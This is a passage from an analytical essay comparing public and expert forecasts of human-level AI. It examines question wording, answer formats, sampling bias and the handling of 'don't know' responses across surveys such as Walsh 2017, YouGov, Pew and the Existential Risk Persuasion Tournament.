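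In another experiment in the same survey, each respondent saw at most one time period. YouGov asked whether automation and AI would create more jobs than they eliminate, and randomly assigned respondents to a version that specified 10, 20 or 50 years, or no period. The answers did not differ significantly between the three periods. Zhang and Dafoe suggest that people may expect disruption soon and recovery later. Or many respondents may pay little attention to a date when they have no others to compare it with. If so, a survey that asked only about HLMI by 2028 might have produced a very different median.

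Some respondents also did not read carefully. About a third of those asked which technologies use robotics did not tick "industrial robots used in manufacturing". *Appendix C* links omissions like this to inattention, using the time people took to finish the survey.

If the public gives middling probabilities to most things, it will seem to expect faster progress than experts do when they consider a milestone unlikely, and slower progress when they consider it almost certain. Researchers thought HLMI very unlikely by 2028, so this comparison was likely to make the public look optimistic. The public could look sceptical in a survey about something that experts expect within a year or two.

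### Respondents with computing or engineering degrees

The YouGov sample included 195 people with a degree in computer science or engineering. They answered the same question in the same format and the same week as everyone else, so comparing them with the other 1,805 avoids most of the problems above.

| | 2028 | 2038 | 2068 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a degree: median | 50% | 70% | 73% |
| Without: median | 54% | 70% | 88% |
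| With a degree: average | 48% | 67% | 69% |
| Without: average | 55% | 71% | 81% |

People with these degrees were slightly more cautious about 2028 and clearly more cautious about 2068. The four-point difference between the medians for 2028 means little, because one of them, 54%, is again a value that no respondent could choose. The averages, which are more informative, differ by 7 points for 2028 and 12 points for 2068.

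This difference is in the same direction as the headline comparison, since the group with more technical training expects slower progress, but it is tiny next to the gap between the public and AI researchers. An engineering degree may have little to do with whatever made AI researchers cautious in 2016. Alternatively, the seven bands and the three rising dates may have raised everyone's answers, in which case AI researchers would also have given higher probabilities on the YouGov questionnaire. Giving AI researchers that questionnaire would separate these explanations, whereas the answers of 195 graduates from many fields cannot show how AI researchers would respond.

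### What remains of the 35 years

The surveys are easier to compare by probability than by date because the public gave probabilities. The public's figures here are medians among people who gave a forecast. The figures for researchers surveyed in 2019 are probabilities for 2030, 2040 and 2070, and come from Zhang and colleagues' fitted curve.

| Group | Milestone | Format | About 10 years | About 20 years | 40 or 50 years |
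|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US public, 2018 | Almost all economically relevant tasks, better than the median human | Fixed-year | 50% | 70% | 88% (50 years) |
| Researchers, 2016 | Every task, better and more cheaply than workers | Fixed-year | 1% | 10% | 30% (40 years) |
| Researchers, 2019 | Over 90% of economically relevant tasks, better than the median person paid to do them | Both | 5% | 18% | 63% (50 years) |
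| Conference attendees, 2018 | 90% of paid tasks, at least as well as a typical human | Fixed-probability | 10% | Between 10% and 50% | 90% (50 years) |

At ten years, the public's median is at least 40 points above that of every expert group, whichever definition and format the experts had. At 20 years, the gap is wider for both groups of researchers and still at least 20 points for the conference attendees. The public may have used the scale loosely, inflating its numbers, so it is safer to conclude that it gave higher probabilities than that it held a considered belief in rapid progress.

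At 50 years, it is uncertain even whether experts or the public thought HLMI more likely. The conference attendees' 90% is about the same as the public's 88%, although fixed-year questions would probably have produced a lower figure for the attendees. Zhang and Dafoe also cite an earlier poll by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, in which experts gave a 90% chance by 2075. That poll defined HLMI as able to do most human professions as well as a typical person, which is closer to the public's definition than to the strict one. Some groups of experts therefore agreed with the public that HLMI would probably arrive within about half a century, and differed mainly on how soon.

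The gap in years depends heavily on which expert survey is used. If the public's 50% date is 2028, the gap is about 15 years with the conference attendees and about 32 with the 2019 researchers. The attendees' definition is closer to the public's, but the 2019 survey used fixed-year questions for some of its researchers and drew on a more typical group of AI authors. Neither survey is fully comparable to the public one, so the evidence supports a gap of one to several decades but not the specific figure of 35 years.

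It is too early to judge which group was more accurate. The earliest year in the public forecast is 2028, and neither survey's definition came with resolution criteria. If HLMI arrives before 2035, the public's 50% date will have been closer than any of these expert groups' dates. That would be weak evidence of foresight, though, because the same respondents gave a 49% chance that weapons of mass destruction would be used within ten years.

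## Walsh's 2017 survey: one question put to researchers and news readers

In Zhang and Dafoe's comparison, the public and the researchers read different definitions of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales, avoided this problem by asking researchers and lay people the same question. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (Walsh, 2017) reports answers from 200 AI researchers, 101 robotics researchers and 548 readers of a news article, collected between 20 January and 5 February 2017.

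All three groups read that HLMI meant a computer able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". They then chose the years by which it would be 10%, 50% and 90% likely, from the same list of options. These are the medians:

| Chance of HLMI | AI researchers | Robotics researchers | Readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2035 | 2033 | 2026 |
| 50% | 2061 | 2065 | 2039 |
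| 90% | 2109 | 2118 | 2060 |

The readers expected HLMI sooner at every level of probability. At 50%, their date was 22 years earlier than the AI researchers' and 26 years earlier than the robotics researchers'. Differences in definition, format or date can't explain this gap, so the remaining explanations are who was sampled and how carefully they answered.

### Seventy occupations

Before the HLMI question, respondents decided whether each of 70 occupations was at risk of automation in the next two decades. The list came from a 2013 study by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, which estimated that 47% of US employment was at risk. A small group of economists and machine-learning researchers had labelled the 70 occupations by hand, and Frey and Osborne used those labels to train a program to classify 702 occupations. Walsh wanted to see whether much larger groups would agree with the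 labels.

On average, AI researchers judged 31.1 of the 70 occupations to be at risk, robotics researchers 29.0 and readers 36.5. Chance could easily explain the difference between the two groups of researchers, but it is unlikely to explain the difference between either group and the readers. The gap between readers and researchers is still modest compared with the disagreement within each group, where the standard deviation was about 11 occupations. If the counts roughly followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen reader would name more occupations than a randomly chosen researcher only about two times in three.

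Careless answers are unlikely to explain the gap. Someone who guessed at random would put 35 of the 70 occupations at risk, so adding guesses to the researchers' answers could raise their average towards 35 but not past it. The readers' average and its entire 95% confidence interval were above 35. Random choices on the HLMI question would pull a group's median towards 2050, because half of the eight options were 2050 or earlier. The readers' 50% date was before 2050 and the researchers' dates were after it, so guessing would have narrowed the gap.

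A habit of answering "at risk" when unsure could explain more. Walsh, in *Expert and Non-expert Opinion About Technological Unemployment*, the 2018 journal version, lists the occupations on which researchers and readers differed most:

| Occupation | Researchers who said "at risk" | Readers who said "at risk" |
|---|---|---|
| Economist | 12% | 39% |
| Electrical engineer | 6% | 33% |
| Technical writer | 31% | 54% |
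| Civil engineer | 6% | 30% |

Almost all the researchers thought engineers were safe, so readers who were unsure could only raise the figure. AI and robotics researchers may also know more about what engineers do, or they may be reluctant to believe a machine could soon do work so close to their own.

The answers about occupations and the HLMI dates agree, but they are not independent evidence. Respondents who put fewer occupations at risk also tended to give later dates for HLMI. Walsh suggests that the researchers were cautious about jobs because they expected HLMI to take longer. But everyone classified the occupations first, so those answers may also have influenced the dates. The median reader put 37 of the 70 occupations at risk within two decades, which is more than half, before being asked when a computer could do "most human professions". A date of around 2039 follows naturally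 from that answer. The median AI researcher had named 33 and the median robotics researcher 29, both less than half, so their earlier answers did not suggest that computers could do most professions within 20 years. The order of the questions could therefore have turned a small difference over jobs into a large difference in dates. Asking half the respondents about HLMI first would have tested this.

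### Readers who followed a link

The lay respondents came to the survey through an article Walsh wrote for The Conversation, a website where academics write for the general public. The article was about Libratus, a program that was beating four of the world's best poker players. In the copy that CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, republished, Walsh goes through earlier games that people had lost to machines, including backgammon, chess and Go. He then cites an estimate that 47% of US jobs are at risk, names taxi drivers, truck drivers and radiographers among those under threat, and invites readers to help make a better prediction by taking the survey.

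This could have made the readers' dates earlier in two ways. First, it could have affected who took part. People who open an article about AI and then volunteer for a survey on it are probably more interested in AI than most, and people who find AI exciting or alarming may expect it sooner. *The Role of Topic Interest in Survey Participation Decisions* starts from the theory that refusals bias a survey's results whenever its topic affects people's decision to take part. It also tests whether payment weakens that effect. Walsh's readers received no payment, though they could nominate a charity for a donation.

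The second is through the article itself. Someone who has just read about a string of victories for machines, and about a study estimating that nearly half of all jobs were at risk, may give an earlier date than they would have before reading it. The article didn't give a date for HLMI, so readers had no year to copy. It also included some reasons for caution, such as that programs would need a few more years to play poker well against four or more people, and that technology would also create jobs.

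Neither effect can be measured from Walsh's data, because every lay respondent both chose to take part and came through the article. Separating them would require at least two more groups, one of people who volunteered through an article on another subject and one of people whom a polling firm recruited without mentioning AI. Reweighting the readers to match the population's age or education would not remove either effect, since interest in AI varies among people of the same age and education.

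It is also unclear how typical the readers were in other respects. Walsh reports that 85% of The Conversation's readers had at least an undergraduate degree. AI Impacts' *Walsh 2017 survey* applies this figure to the respondents, but none of the eight survey questions asked about education, so the figure must describe the site's audience. The Conversation's *2016 Stakeholder Report* gives 67% for readers of the US edition, and adds that nearly 85% of the reading of its articles took place on other websites. If people found the poker article on one of those sites, The Conversation's audience figures may not describe them. The respondents were probably better educated than the general public, but nobody knows by how much, or how many of them worked in computing.

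The results for occupations cover only 473 of the 548 readers who responded, and Walsh doesn't explain the difference. Perhaps some people gave up before classifying all 70 occupations. If they also missed the HLMI question, which came last, the readers' dates come only from those patient enough to finish, within a group that was already unusual.

The researchers selected themselves too. Walsh reports no response rate for the AI authors, and he kept sending questionnaires to robotics researchers until at least 100 had replied. But the researchers received the survey directly rather than at the end of an article about AI's successes.

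### Dates past the end of the list

No respondent could have chosen 2039, 2061 or 2109. The options were 2025, 2030, 2040, 2050, 2075, 2100, "after 2100" and "never", and Walsh estimated each median by interpolating between the two nearest dates. A median of 2039 means that fewer than half of the readers chose 2030 or earlier, and at least half chose 2040 or earlier. If people picked the first listed year by which they thought HLMI was 50% likely, the median reader's own date was somewhere between 2030 and 2040. The same reasoning gives a range for every median in the survey:

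| Chance of HLMI | Median reader | Median researcher (AI or robotics) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2025 to 2030 | 2030 to 2040 | 0 to 15 years |
| 50% | 2030 to 2040 | 2050 to 2075 | 10 to 45 years |
| 90% | 2050 to 2075 | After 2100 | More than 25 years |

At 50%, the readers' date is at least ten years earlier with any method of interpolation. The figures of 22 and 26 years are reasonable estimates, but the range of possible values is wide.

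The researchers' median 90% dates depend on an assumption, because the answer "after 2100" has no upper limit. To get medians of 2109 for AI researchers and 2118 for robotics researchers, Walsh had to assign that answer a specific year, which he doesn't report. If he used 2125, the medians fall 36% and 72% of the way from 2100 to that year. With 2200 instead, the same answers would give medians of 2136 and 2172, and the gap between readers and AI researchers would grow from 49 years to 76. The answers show only that more than half of the researchers chose "after 2100" or "never".

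The American Community Survey, a large government survey of US households, puts a plus sign after a median that falls in an open-ended top category, according to a guide from the National Academies. In that style, the 90% date for both groups of researchers would be "2100+".

With a shorter list of options, even a 50% date can fall in the open-ended category. Walsh describes a 2016 poll in which the AI researcher Oren Etzioni asked fellows of a leading AI association when superintelligence would arrive. The options were the next 10 years, 10 to 25 years, more than 25 years and never. Of the 80 fellows who replied, 67.5% chose "more than 25 years", which could mean 2045 or 2500.

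### Experts who agreed with the readers

Walsh took his HLMI question from Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, who polled four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. The 170 responses gave a median 50% date of 2040, almost the same as the 2039 that Walsh's readers gave. The size of the gap between readers and experts therefore depends on which experts they are compared with:

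| Experts | Responses | 50% date | Years after the readers' date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom: conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI) | 72 | 2040 | 1 |
| Müller and Bostrom: conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 2048 | 9 |
| Müller and Bostrom: Greek AI association | 26 | 2050 | 11 |
| Müller and Bostrom: 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 | 2050 | 11 |
| Walsh: AI researchers | 200 | 2061 | 22 |
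| Walsh: robotics researchers | 101 | 2065 | 26 |

Walsh's explanation is that people who attend AGI conferences are likely to believe that AGI is coming soon. About 65% of them completed the survey, compared with 29% of the most-cited authors and 10% of members of the Greek association, so they made up over two-fifths of the responses.

This explains only part of the difference. Without the AGI group, Müller and Bostrom's median would have been between 2048 and 2050, because the medians of the other three groups all fall in that range. That is still at least 11 years earlier than the date Walsh's AI researchers gave.

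Some of the remaining difference may come from sceptics who refused to answer. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known critic of AI, told Müller and Bostrom, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." They pressed 28 people who hadn't replied, and three responded. Those responses gave no sign that the missing experts expected later dates, but they are too few to settle much. The questions also differed in small ways. Müller and Bostrom let people choose any year up to 5000 and told them to assume that science would continue without major disruption. They also left "never" out of their medians. This matters little at 50% probability, where 4% chose "never", but more at 90%, where 17% did.

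The match between 2039 and 2040 is also slightly misleading, because the surveys were about four years apart. The readers expected to wait 22 years for a 50% chance of HLMI, and Müller and Bostrom's experts expected to wait about 27. That five-year gap is still far smaller than the one Walsh found, so a writer who used the earlier poll as "the expert view" could reasonably have reported that experts and the public nearly agreed.

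Even mainstream AI researchers can differ a good deal. The 2016 survey of researchers also gave a 50% date of 2061, but for a much harder milestone, and Walsh's AI researchers answered in the format that usually produces earlier dates. The comparison is rough because the two surveys combined individual answers differently, but Walsh seems to have surveyed an unusually cautious group of experts.

### How much of the gap belongs to the public

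Among the people Walsh surveyed, news readers clearly gave earlier dates than researchers. Extending that result to the public requires other evidence, because the readers' interest in AI or the article itself might have produced the whole gap. That would mean they moved the readers' 50% date forward by at least 22 years. Differences among researchers give a rough idea of how much interest can matter. In Müller and Bostrom's poll, AGI specialists gave dates 8 to 10 years earlier than the other groups. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* reports an 18-year difference between AGI researchers and other AI researchers in a collection of predictions made publicly since 2000. An 18-year effect would remove much of Walsh's gap but leave the readers' date slightly earlier. The 2018 survey of Americans did not recruit respondents through an article about AI, and it also found that the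 public gave earlier dates than researchers, so the direction of Walsh's result probably holds for the public at that time.

In the same collection of predictions, people who were neither AI researchers nor futurists had a median date of 2101, half a century later than AI researchers in general. These people had chosen to make predictions in public, so they represent the population no better than Walsh's readers do, but the choice of lay people evidently matters as much as the choice of experts. The 22-year gap is therefore a fair estimate for these readers and these AI researchers, but it does not generalize well to the public and experts as a whole.

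Walsh concluded that society might have more time to adapt than the public feared, and that public expectations might need dampening. This assumes that the researchers were right. Expert forecasts have since moved towards the readers' date, reaching 2047 in the 2023 survey by Stein-Perlman, Salvatier and colleagues. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in spring 2026 the median expert expected AGI in 2050 if it comes this century. Walsh's readers will have been closer than his AI researchers if HLMI in his sense arrives before 2050, the midpoint between the two groups' 50% dates.

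## National polls on artificial general intelligence: undefined terms and "don't know" answers

Walsh asked everyone the same clear question, but nobody knows how well his news readers represented the public. National polls recruit much better samples of lay people, but many ask about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose name for AI with broad human-level ability, and respondents may not agree on what that milestone is. Analysts also have to decide how to treat people who won't give a date.

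### Sweden: "will" or "will not"

For *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025), Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza invited a random sample of 4,046 Swedish adults to take an online survey, then posted a paper version to those who hadn't replied. They received 1,026 responses (25%) between June and October 2024.

Their paper reports a result for AGI, but the questionnaire never used the term. It asked whether AI development would lead, "in the future or not", to "computers or robots that can perform all types of jobs as well as humans". Respondents could choose "will lead to" or "will not lead to", and those who chose the first then picked one of six periods, from less than 1 year to more than 20 years. Another question in the same format asked about "superintelligent machines that become impossible for humans to control". Neither question had a "don't know" option.

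| | All types of jobs | Uncontrollable superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Within 5 years | 4.8% | 3.1% |
| 6 to 10 years | 8.3% | 6.4% |
| 11 to 20 years | 9.8% | 13.7% |
| More than 20 years | 5.4% | 10.8% |
| Will not happen | 71.6% | 66.1% |
| No usable answer (share of all 1,026) | 8.6% | 8.7% |

The paper labels the "will not" answers "never", which is stronger than what people chose. Someone who gave the milestone a 30% chance had to answer "will not". Someone who expected it in 2150 may also have had to answer "will not" if they took "the future" to mean the next few decades.

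Only 17% of respondents said AI would not lead to very significant medical advances, so they were not dismissing everything about AI. But an earlier question may have made some of them more likely to answer "will not". The survey began with unemployment, and 59% said AI would not cause a very large increase in it. The two questions are different, because machines could become capable of every job without employers using them. But someone who has just predicted that jobs are safe may be reluctant to predict such machines.

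More people expected uncontrollable superintelligence (34%) than machines that could do every job (28%). This is odd, because a machine intelligent enough to escape human control could presumably also do intellectual jobs such as accounting. Perhaps "all types of jobs" made respondents think of work like nursing and hairdressing, while superintelligence made them think only of intellectual ability. If so, many respondents judged the milestone that the paper calls AGI mostly by whether machines could replace manual skill and human contact.

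Fors Connolly and colleagues note that their wording resembles the question on full automation of labour, for which AI researchers gave a 50% date of 2116, and that this wording may have made respondents more sceptical. In a rough comparison using the researchers' raw answers, 23% of Swedes who answered expected machines to do all jobs within 20 years, while about 15% of the researchers asked in 2023 to name a year thought full automation would be at least 50% likely within 20 years. The researchers' true share may be somewhat higher, because many people choose round numbers such as 20. At least half of the researchers thought HLMI, which concerns tasks instead of occupations, would be at least 50% likely within 20 years.

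The Swedish public therefore looks slightly more optimistic than researchers when compared with their answers on full automation, and much more sceptical when compared with their answers to the other question. The full automation question is the closer match, although the Swedish poll set an easier standard because machines only had to equal people and could cost more. The 72% isn't evidence that the public expects slower progress than experts do, because researchers were at least as doubtful when asked about jobs.

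### Same expectations, different dates

The Swedish question at least described a milestone. When a poll only names one, respondents have to supply the description themselves.

If a poll doesn't define AGI, two people who expect the same progress in AI can give dates for it that are decades apart. Suppose two invented respondents, Maja and Nils, both expect AI to write and translate as well as professionals by 2027, to do most office work by 2035, and to do every job, including plumbing and nursing, by 2060. A pollster asks them when AGI will arrive. Maja takes AGI to mean a system that can talk sensibly about anything and answers 2027. Nils takes it to mean a replacement for all human labour and answers 2060, 33 years later.

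Different readings of "AGI" can also create a gap between groups. If everyone shared these expectations, but 60% of the public and only 20% of experts read "AGI" as Maja does, then the same share of each group would expect AGI before 2030.

Forecasts of AI capability vary widely with the task. In *Survey: Artificial Intelligence*, YouGov (2025) asked 1,122 US adults from its opt-in panel how capable AI would be at 22 tasks "a decade from now", compared with people who do them professionally. For translating languages, 76% thought AI would be at least equal to professionals. The share was 56% for scientific research, 43% for surgery and 26% for complex ethical decisions. The respondents, date and scale were the same for every task, so only the task can explain the 50-point range.

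At most 26% of respondents could have said that AI would match professionals at all 22 tasks, because only 26% said so about ethical decisions, the task with the lowest figure. If a poll defined AGI as matching professionals at "most" of these tasks, a much larger share of the same people could say they expect it.

Some people will think that AGI already exists, depending on what they compare it with. In the same poll, 65% thought AI was already at least as good as professional translators, but only 25% thought it was at least as good as therapists. Whether AI has reached "human level" also depends on which human it is compared with. In YouGov's *Do Americans think AI is smarter than Donald Trump?*, respondents compared AI's thinking ability with that of 13 public figures and with their own. The astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson was the only one of the 14 whom more people rated above AI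 than below it. Anyone who rates AI above themselves could reasonably say that human-level AI already exists. In an earlier poll by Public First, a British research company, 28% believed that human-level AGI had already happened.

### Testing the label

The best test would randomly assign members of the public to different definitions of AGI and ask some of them what they took the term to mean. The nearest thing is a comparison of labels in the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, which the Sentience Institute, a US research group, uses to track opinion on AI. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) reports US adults' answers from 2023. The question began "If you had to guess, how many years from now", and the survey left most of its terms undefined. The median answer, excluding people who said the milestone would never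 happen, was two years for AGI but five years for both human-level AI and superintelligence, according to the summary *Public opinion on AI safety*.

Specialists use "AGI" and "human-level AI" almost interchangeably, and superintelligence is harder to achieve than either. Respondents who shared those meanings should have given AGI and human-level AI about the same date and superintelligence a later one. They may have taken "general" to mean "in general use". The three-year difference may exaggerate the effect, because people guess in round numbers and a small shift in opinion can move the median from one popular answer to the next. But if respondents had known what "AGI" meant, the label probably would not have led them to give an earlier date at all.

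A long definition helps less than one might expect. In autumn 2025 the polling firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 US adults for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) prints the descriptions that respondents read. They were told that "expert-level AI" can "perform as well as skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks", and were given seven examples, including original research, medical diagnosis and university teaching. The institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 49% expected expert-level AI within two years and 49% expected superhuman AI within five.

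The definition is detailed, but it leaves unclear whether AI must manage all seven examples or only several. One of them is carrying out multi-year business plans without human help, which nobody could easily confirm within two years. The descriptions also contained hints about timing. Respondents read that several companies were working on expert-level AI, and that many researchers thought superhuman AI could follow it "within months or even weeks". They don't seem to have taken the second hint very seriously, since few expected superhuman AI to follow quickly.

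| Poll | Milestone | Answer options | "Don't know" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden, 2024 (Fors Connolly and colleagues) | Computers or robots that do all types of jobs as well as humans | Will or will not, then six periods | Not offered; 9% gave no usable answer | 13% within 10 years; 72% "will not" |
| US, 2023 (Anthis and colleagues) | AGI, by name | A number of years, or never | Respondents told to guess | Median of 2 years, without "never" |
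| US, August 2025 (YouGov) | Matching professionals at each of 22 tasks in a decade | Five levels from much better to much worse | 10% to 18%, depending on the task | 26% to 76% at least equal |
| US, autumn 2025 (Bryson Gillette) | Expert-level AI, with seven examples | Already exists, five periods, never | Offered as "not sure" | 49% within 2 years |

About 5% of Swedes expected AI to do all jobs within five years, while 49% of Americans expected expert-level AI within two years. The polls differed in country, year, milestone and answer options, so we can't tell how much of the difference is due to national optimism.

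Two American polls from the same year are harder to reconcile. Public First (2025) found that just over 21% of Americans expected AGI before the end of the decade. In the other poll, more than twice that share expected it within two years of autumn 2025. The later deadline should have produced the higher share, because anything that arrives by the earlier deadline also arrives by the later one. Respondents in the two polls almost certainly had different milestones in mind.

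### Leaving out "never"

The AIMS medians describe only people who expected the milestone to arrive. Leaving out everyone else can change the median substantially. In the Swedish data, the median answer among people who thought machines would be able to do all jobs was 11 to 15 years, but the median among everyone who answered was that it would not happen.

For medical advances, the median forecast is 6 to 10 years with or without the "never" answers, because so few people gave them. Leaving out these answers distorts results most when the milestone is controversial, as AGI is. If a public survey leaves them out and an expert survey keeps them, the public will seem to expect faster progress than it does.

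### What "don't know" can mean

A person who answers "don't know" when asked when AGI will arrive may never have thought about it. Another may have thought about it carefully and find 2030 and 2090 equally believable. A third may think the question makes no sense, because they don't see intelligence as a single scale with a human level on it.

Some people who answer "don't know" have no forecast. Others have a very wide one, and leaving them out makes the group look more certain than it is. Still others may have a view closer to "never" than to any date. Pollsters who record all of these answers as "don't know" can't tell them apart, though they could with a follow-up question.

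The share of people who answer "not sure" depends heavily on the subject. In June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) asked US adults whether the US or China was more advanced in developing AI, and 33% were not sure, even though the question was about the present and they could have looked up the evidence. In the YouGov poll, 10% were unsure how AI would compare with professional translators in a decade, and 18% were unsure about predicting the stock market. A high figure can therefore reflect a hard question as well as a lack of public interest.

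The share of "don't know" answers also varies with how much respondents use AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Topline Report* on AI (2026) gives results from a probability sample of 1,320 US adults on AI's likely effect on the country over ten years. Overall, 8% were not sure, but the figure was 15% among people who hadn't used AI in the past month and 5% among heavy users. More than half of the non-users expected a negative effect, compared with 29% of heavy users. Dropping unsure respondents therefore removes a larger share of non-users, who are more pessimistic, than of heavy users.

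Dropping the unsure respondents changes the result only slightly in this case. Of those who remain, 42% expect a negative effect. Assuming instead that unsure people in each group would split like the others in that group gives about 43%. That assumption may be wrong, because non-users who can't answer may think differently from non-users who can, and reweighting by AI use would not reveal the difference.

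Zhang and Dafoe filled in missing answers with the average forecast, which makes people without an opinion appear to have a moderate one.

The Swedish survey didn't offer a "don't know" option. The number of people without a usable answer ranged only from 77 to 89 across its six questions, although medical advances are surely easier to judge than uncontrollable superintelligence. Most of these people therefore probably skipped the whole set of questions. Respondents who were unsure about AGI seem to have picked an answer anyway, and with only two options, many may have chosen "will not".

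The "no answer" category can include different responses within one survey. Pew Research Center (2025) explains that when a question offers "not sure" as an option, "no answer" includes only people who skipped the question online or refused to answer by telephone. When "not sure" isn't offered, "no answer" also includes telephone respondents who said they didn't know.

### How much the missing answers could change

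Readers can calculate limits on how much "don't know" answers could change a poll's result without guessing what those answers mean. Suppose 30% of respondents answer "don't know" and 60% of the rest expect AGI by 2035. The people who expect AGI by then make up 42% of all respondents (0.6 × 70 = 42). That share stays at 42% if none of the unsure respondents lean towards the same view, and rises to 72% if all of them do.

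If a share *d* of respondents answers "don't know" and a share *p* of the rest expects the milestone, the share of all respondents who expect it lies between (1 − *d*)*p* and (1 − *d*)*p* + *d*. The width of this range is always *d*. Reporting a *p* of 60% as the figure for all respondents means assuming that unsure people would split exactly like everyone else.

These bounds can show whether the direction of a gap between the public and experts depends on how the unsure people would answer. If 5% of experts don't know and 80% of the others expect AGI by 2035, the expert share is between 76% and 81%. That is entirely above the public's range, so a larger share of experts than of the public expects AGI by then. If only 70% of the other experts expect it, the expert range is about 67% to 72%, which overlaps the public's range, so the direction of the gap is unknown.

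In the YouGov poll, 56% thought AI would at least equal professional scientists at research in a decade, and 17% were not sure. Depending on how the unsure respondents would have answered, the share of all respondents could be anywhere from 56% to 73%. Excluding the unsure gives 67%. All these figures are majorities before allowing for the poll's margin of error of about four points.

For customer service, by contrast, 46% thought AI would be at least equal to people and 11% were not sure, so the share expecting this is between 46% and 57%, depending on how the unsure are counted. Excluding them raises it to 52%. A journalist using that figure could report that most Americans expect AI to at least match customer service workers within a decade, although fewer than half of respondents gave that answer.

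For the Swedish question about jobs, the bounds put "will not" between 65% and 74% of respondents, so it remains the majority answer however the missing answers are counted. These bounds exclude the three-quarters of the sample who never replied. Including all 4,046 people invited would widen the range to between 17% and 93%.

### Pew's matched questions

McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, avoided several of these problems by asking 5,410 US adults and 1,013 AI experts the same questions in 2024. The adults came from a panel that Pew recruits by random sampling of home addresses, and the experts had written for or presented at AI conferences. However, no respondent gave a year or a numerical probability for any milestone. For instance, 40% of adults thought it likely that AI would think on its own within 20 years,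 while 48% of experts thought it unlikely, but respondents had to decide for themselves what thinking on its own would involve. Adults were often less sure than experts. On AI's overall effect on the country, 16% of adults and 6% of experts were unsure, and on whether AI would do better at customer service today, 16% of adults and 4% of experts were unsure. More experts than adults were unsure whether government would regulate AI too much or too little (21% against 16%). Because the questions were worded the same way, the two groups can sometimes be compared despite the unsure answers. For example, 62% of experts expected AI to reduce the number of jobs for truck drivers over the next 20 years, compared with 33% of adults, and another 21% of adults were not sure. Even if every unsure adult had expected fewer jobs, the public's share would have been 54%, still below the experts' share. Respondents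 who expected fewer jobs could have had in mind a loss of a few thousand or of nearly all of them.

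## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament: percentages, odds and a scored comparison

Pew's respondents chose between words such as "likely" and "unlikely", so researchers could not score their accuracy. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts, superforecasters and members of the public for numerical probabilities, and enough of its questions have since resolved to compare the groups' accuracy. In the same project, putting the question about human extinction to the public in a different way lowered the median answer by a factor of 750,000, by far the largest effect of question design in any of these surveys.

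### Four months of forecasting

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. It had 169 participants, of whom 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts, although a forum summary, *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, reverses the two numbers. Only 32 of the experts specialized in AI. The others worked on biological, nuclear or climate risks, or on long-run threats to humanity in general.

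In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Rodriguez and Harris (2024) interviewed Karger, the institute's research director, about how the tournament worked. Participants first made forecasts alone, then joined a team of people like themselves, and later a mixed team of experts and superforecasters. In the last stage, each team looked at the other teams' forecasts. Everyone answered the main questions about extinction and a random selection of shorter-run questions.

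The institute set money aside for accuracy bonuses in 2024 and 2030. It used a proper scoring rule, under which people expect to do best by reporting what they believe. It also paid cash prizes to participants whose teammates voted their comments and explanations the most useful. A small bonus for being right about 2100 would motivate few people, so on the longest questions the institute rewarded participants for predicting what superforecasters and other experts would say. But the headline figures for extinction come from a separate answer, in which participants gave their own beliefs with no reward for accuracy.

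To gauge the public's view, the institute surveyed 912 college graduates through Prolific, an online platform that pays people to take part in research. They answered some of the same questions, but without teammates or four months of discussion. They were also better educated than the public as a whole.

### The risk of extinction in percentages

These are the median probabilities each group gave:

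| By 2100 | Public | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% | 1% | 6% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% | 0.38% | 3% |

The public's answers were between those of the other two groups and closer to the experts'. Karger at first wondered whether the institute had learned anything it couldn't have found out by asking random people on the internet.

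Differences in definition are unlikely to explain the gap between experts and superforecasters. The organizers spent about six months defining the questions, and their description of an AI-caused catastrophe ran to three pages. The makeup of the two groups is a bigger concern. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which many people consider extinction risk a priority, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. That probably raised the experts' figure. But three superforecasters told Karger they wouldn't take part because they thought the experts were wrong about the risks. If many sceptics stayed away for that reason, superforecasters in general would give a figure even lower than 1%.

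Four months of debate changed few minds. AI experts began with a median of 6% for AI-caused extinction and ended with 3%, while superforecasters went from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap halved in percentage points, but the ratio of the experts' median to the superforecasters' fell only from twelve to about eight. Karger is wary of reading much into this change because news about AI could have caused it. About half of the experts also dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

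These figures don't show which group expects faster progress in AI, because someone can expect very capable AI soon and still think it won't kill everyone. In a later project, the institute gathered 22 people with strong views on AI risk. The worried group put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 25% and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. Yet the two groups gave almost the same probability, 88% and 90%, to AI outperforming humans in at least 95% of economically relevant domains by then.

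The tournament's questions about progress are a better guide to how fast each group expected AI to advance. One asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%, so experts expected faster progress. The public's extinction figures can't be used to rank the public on this, because they don't measure expectations about progress.

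### From 1 in 20 to 1 in 15 million

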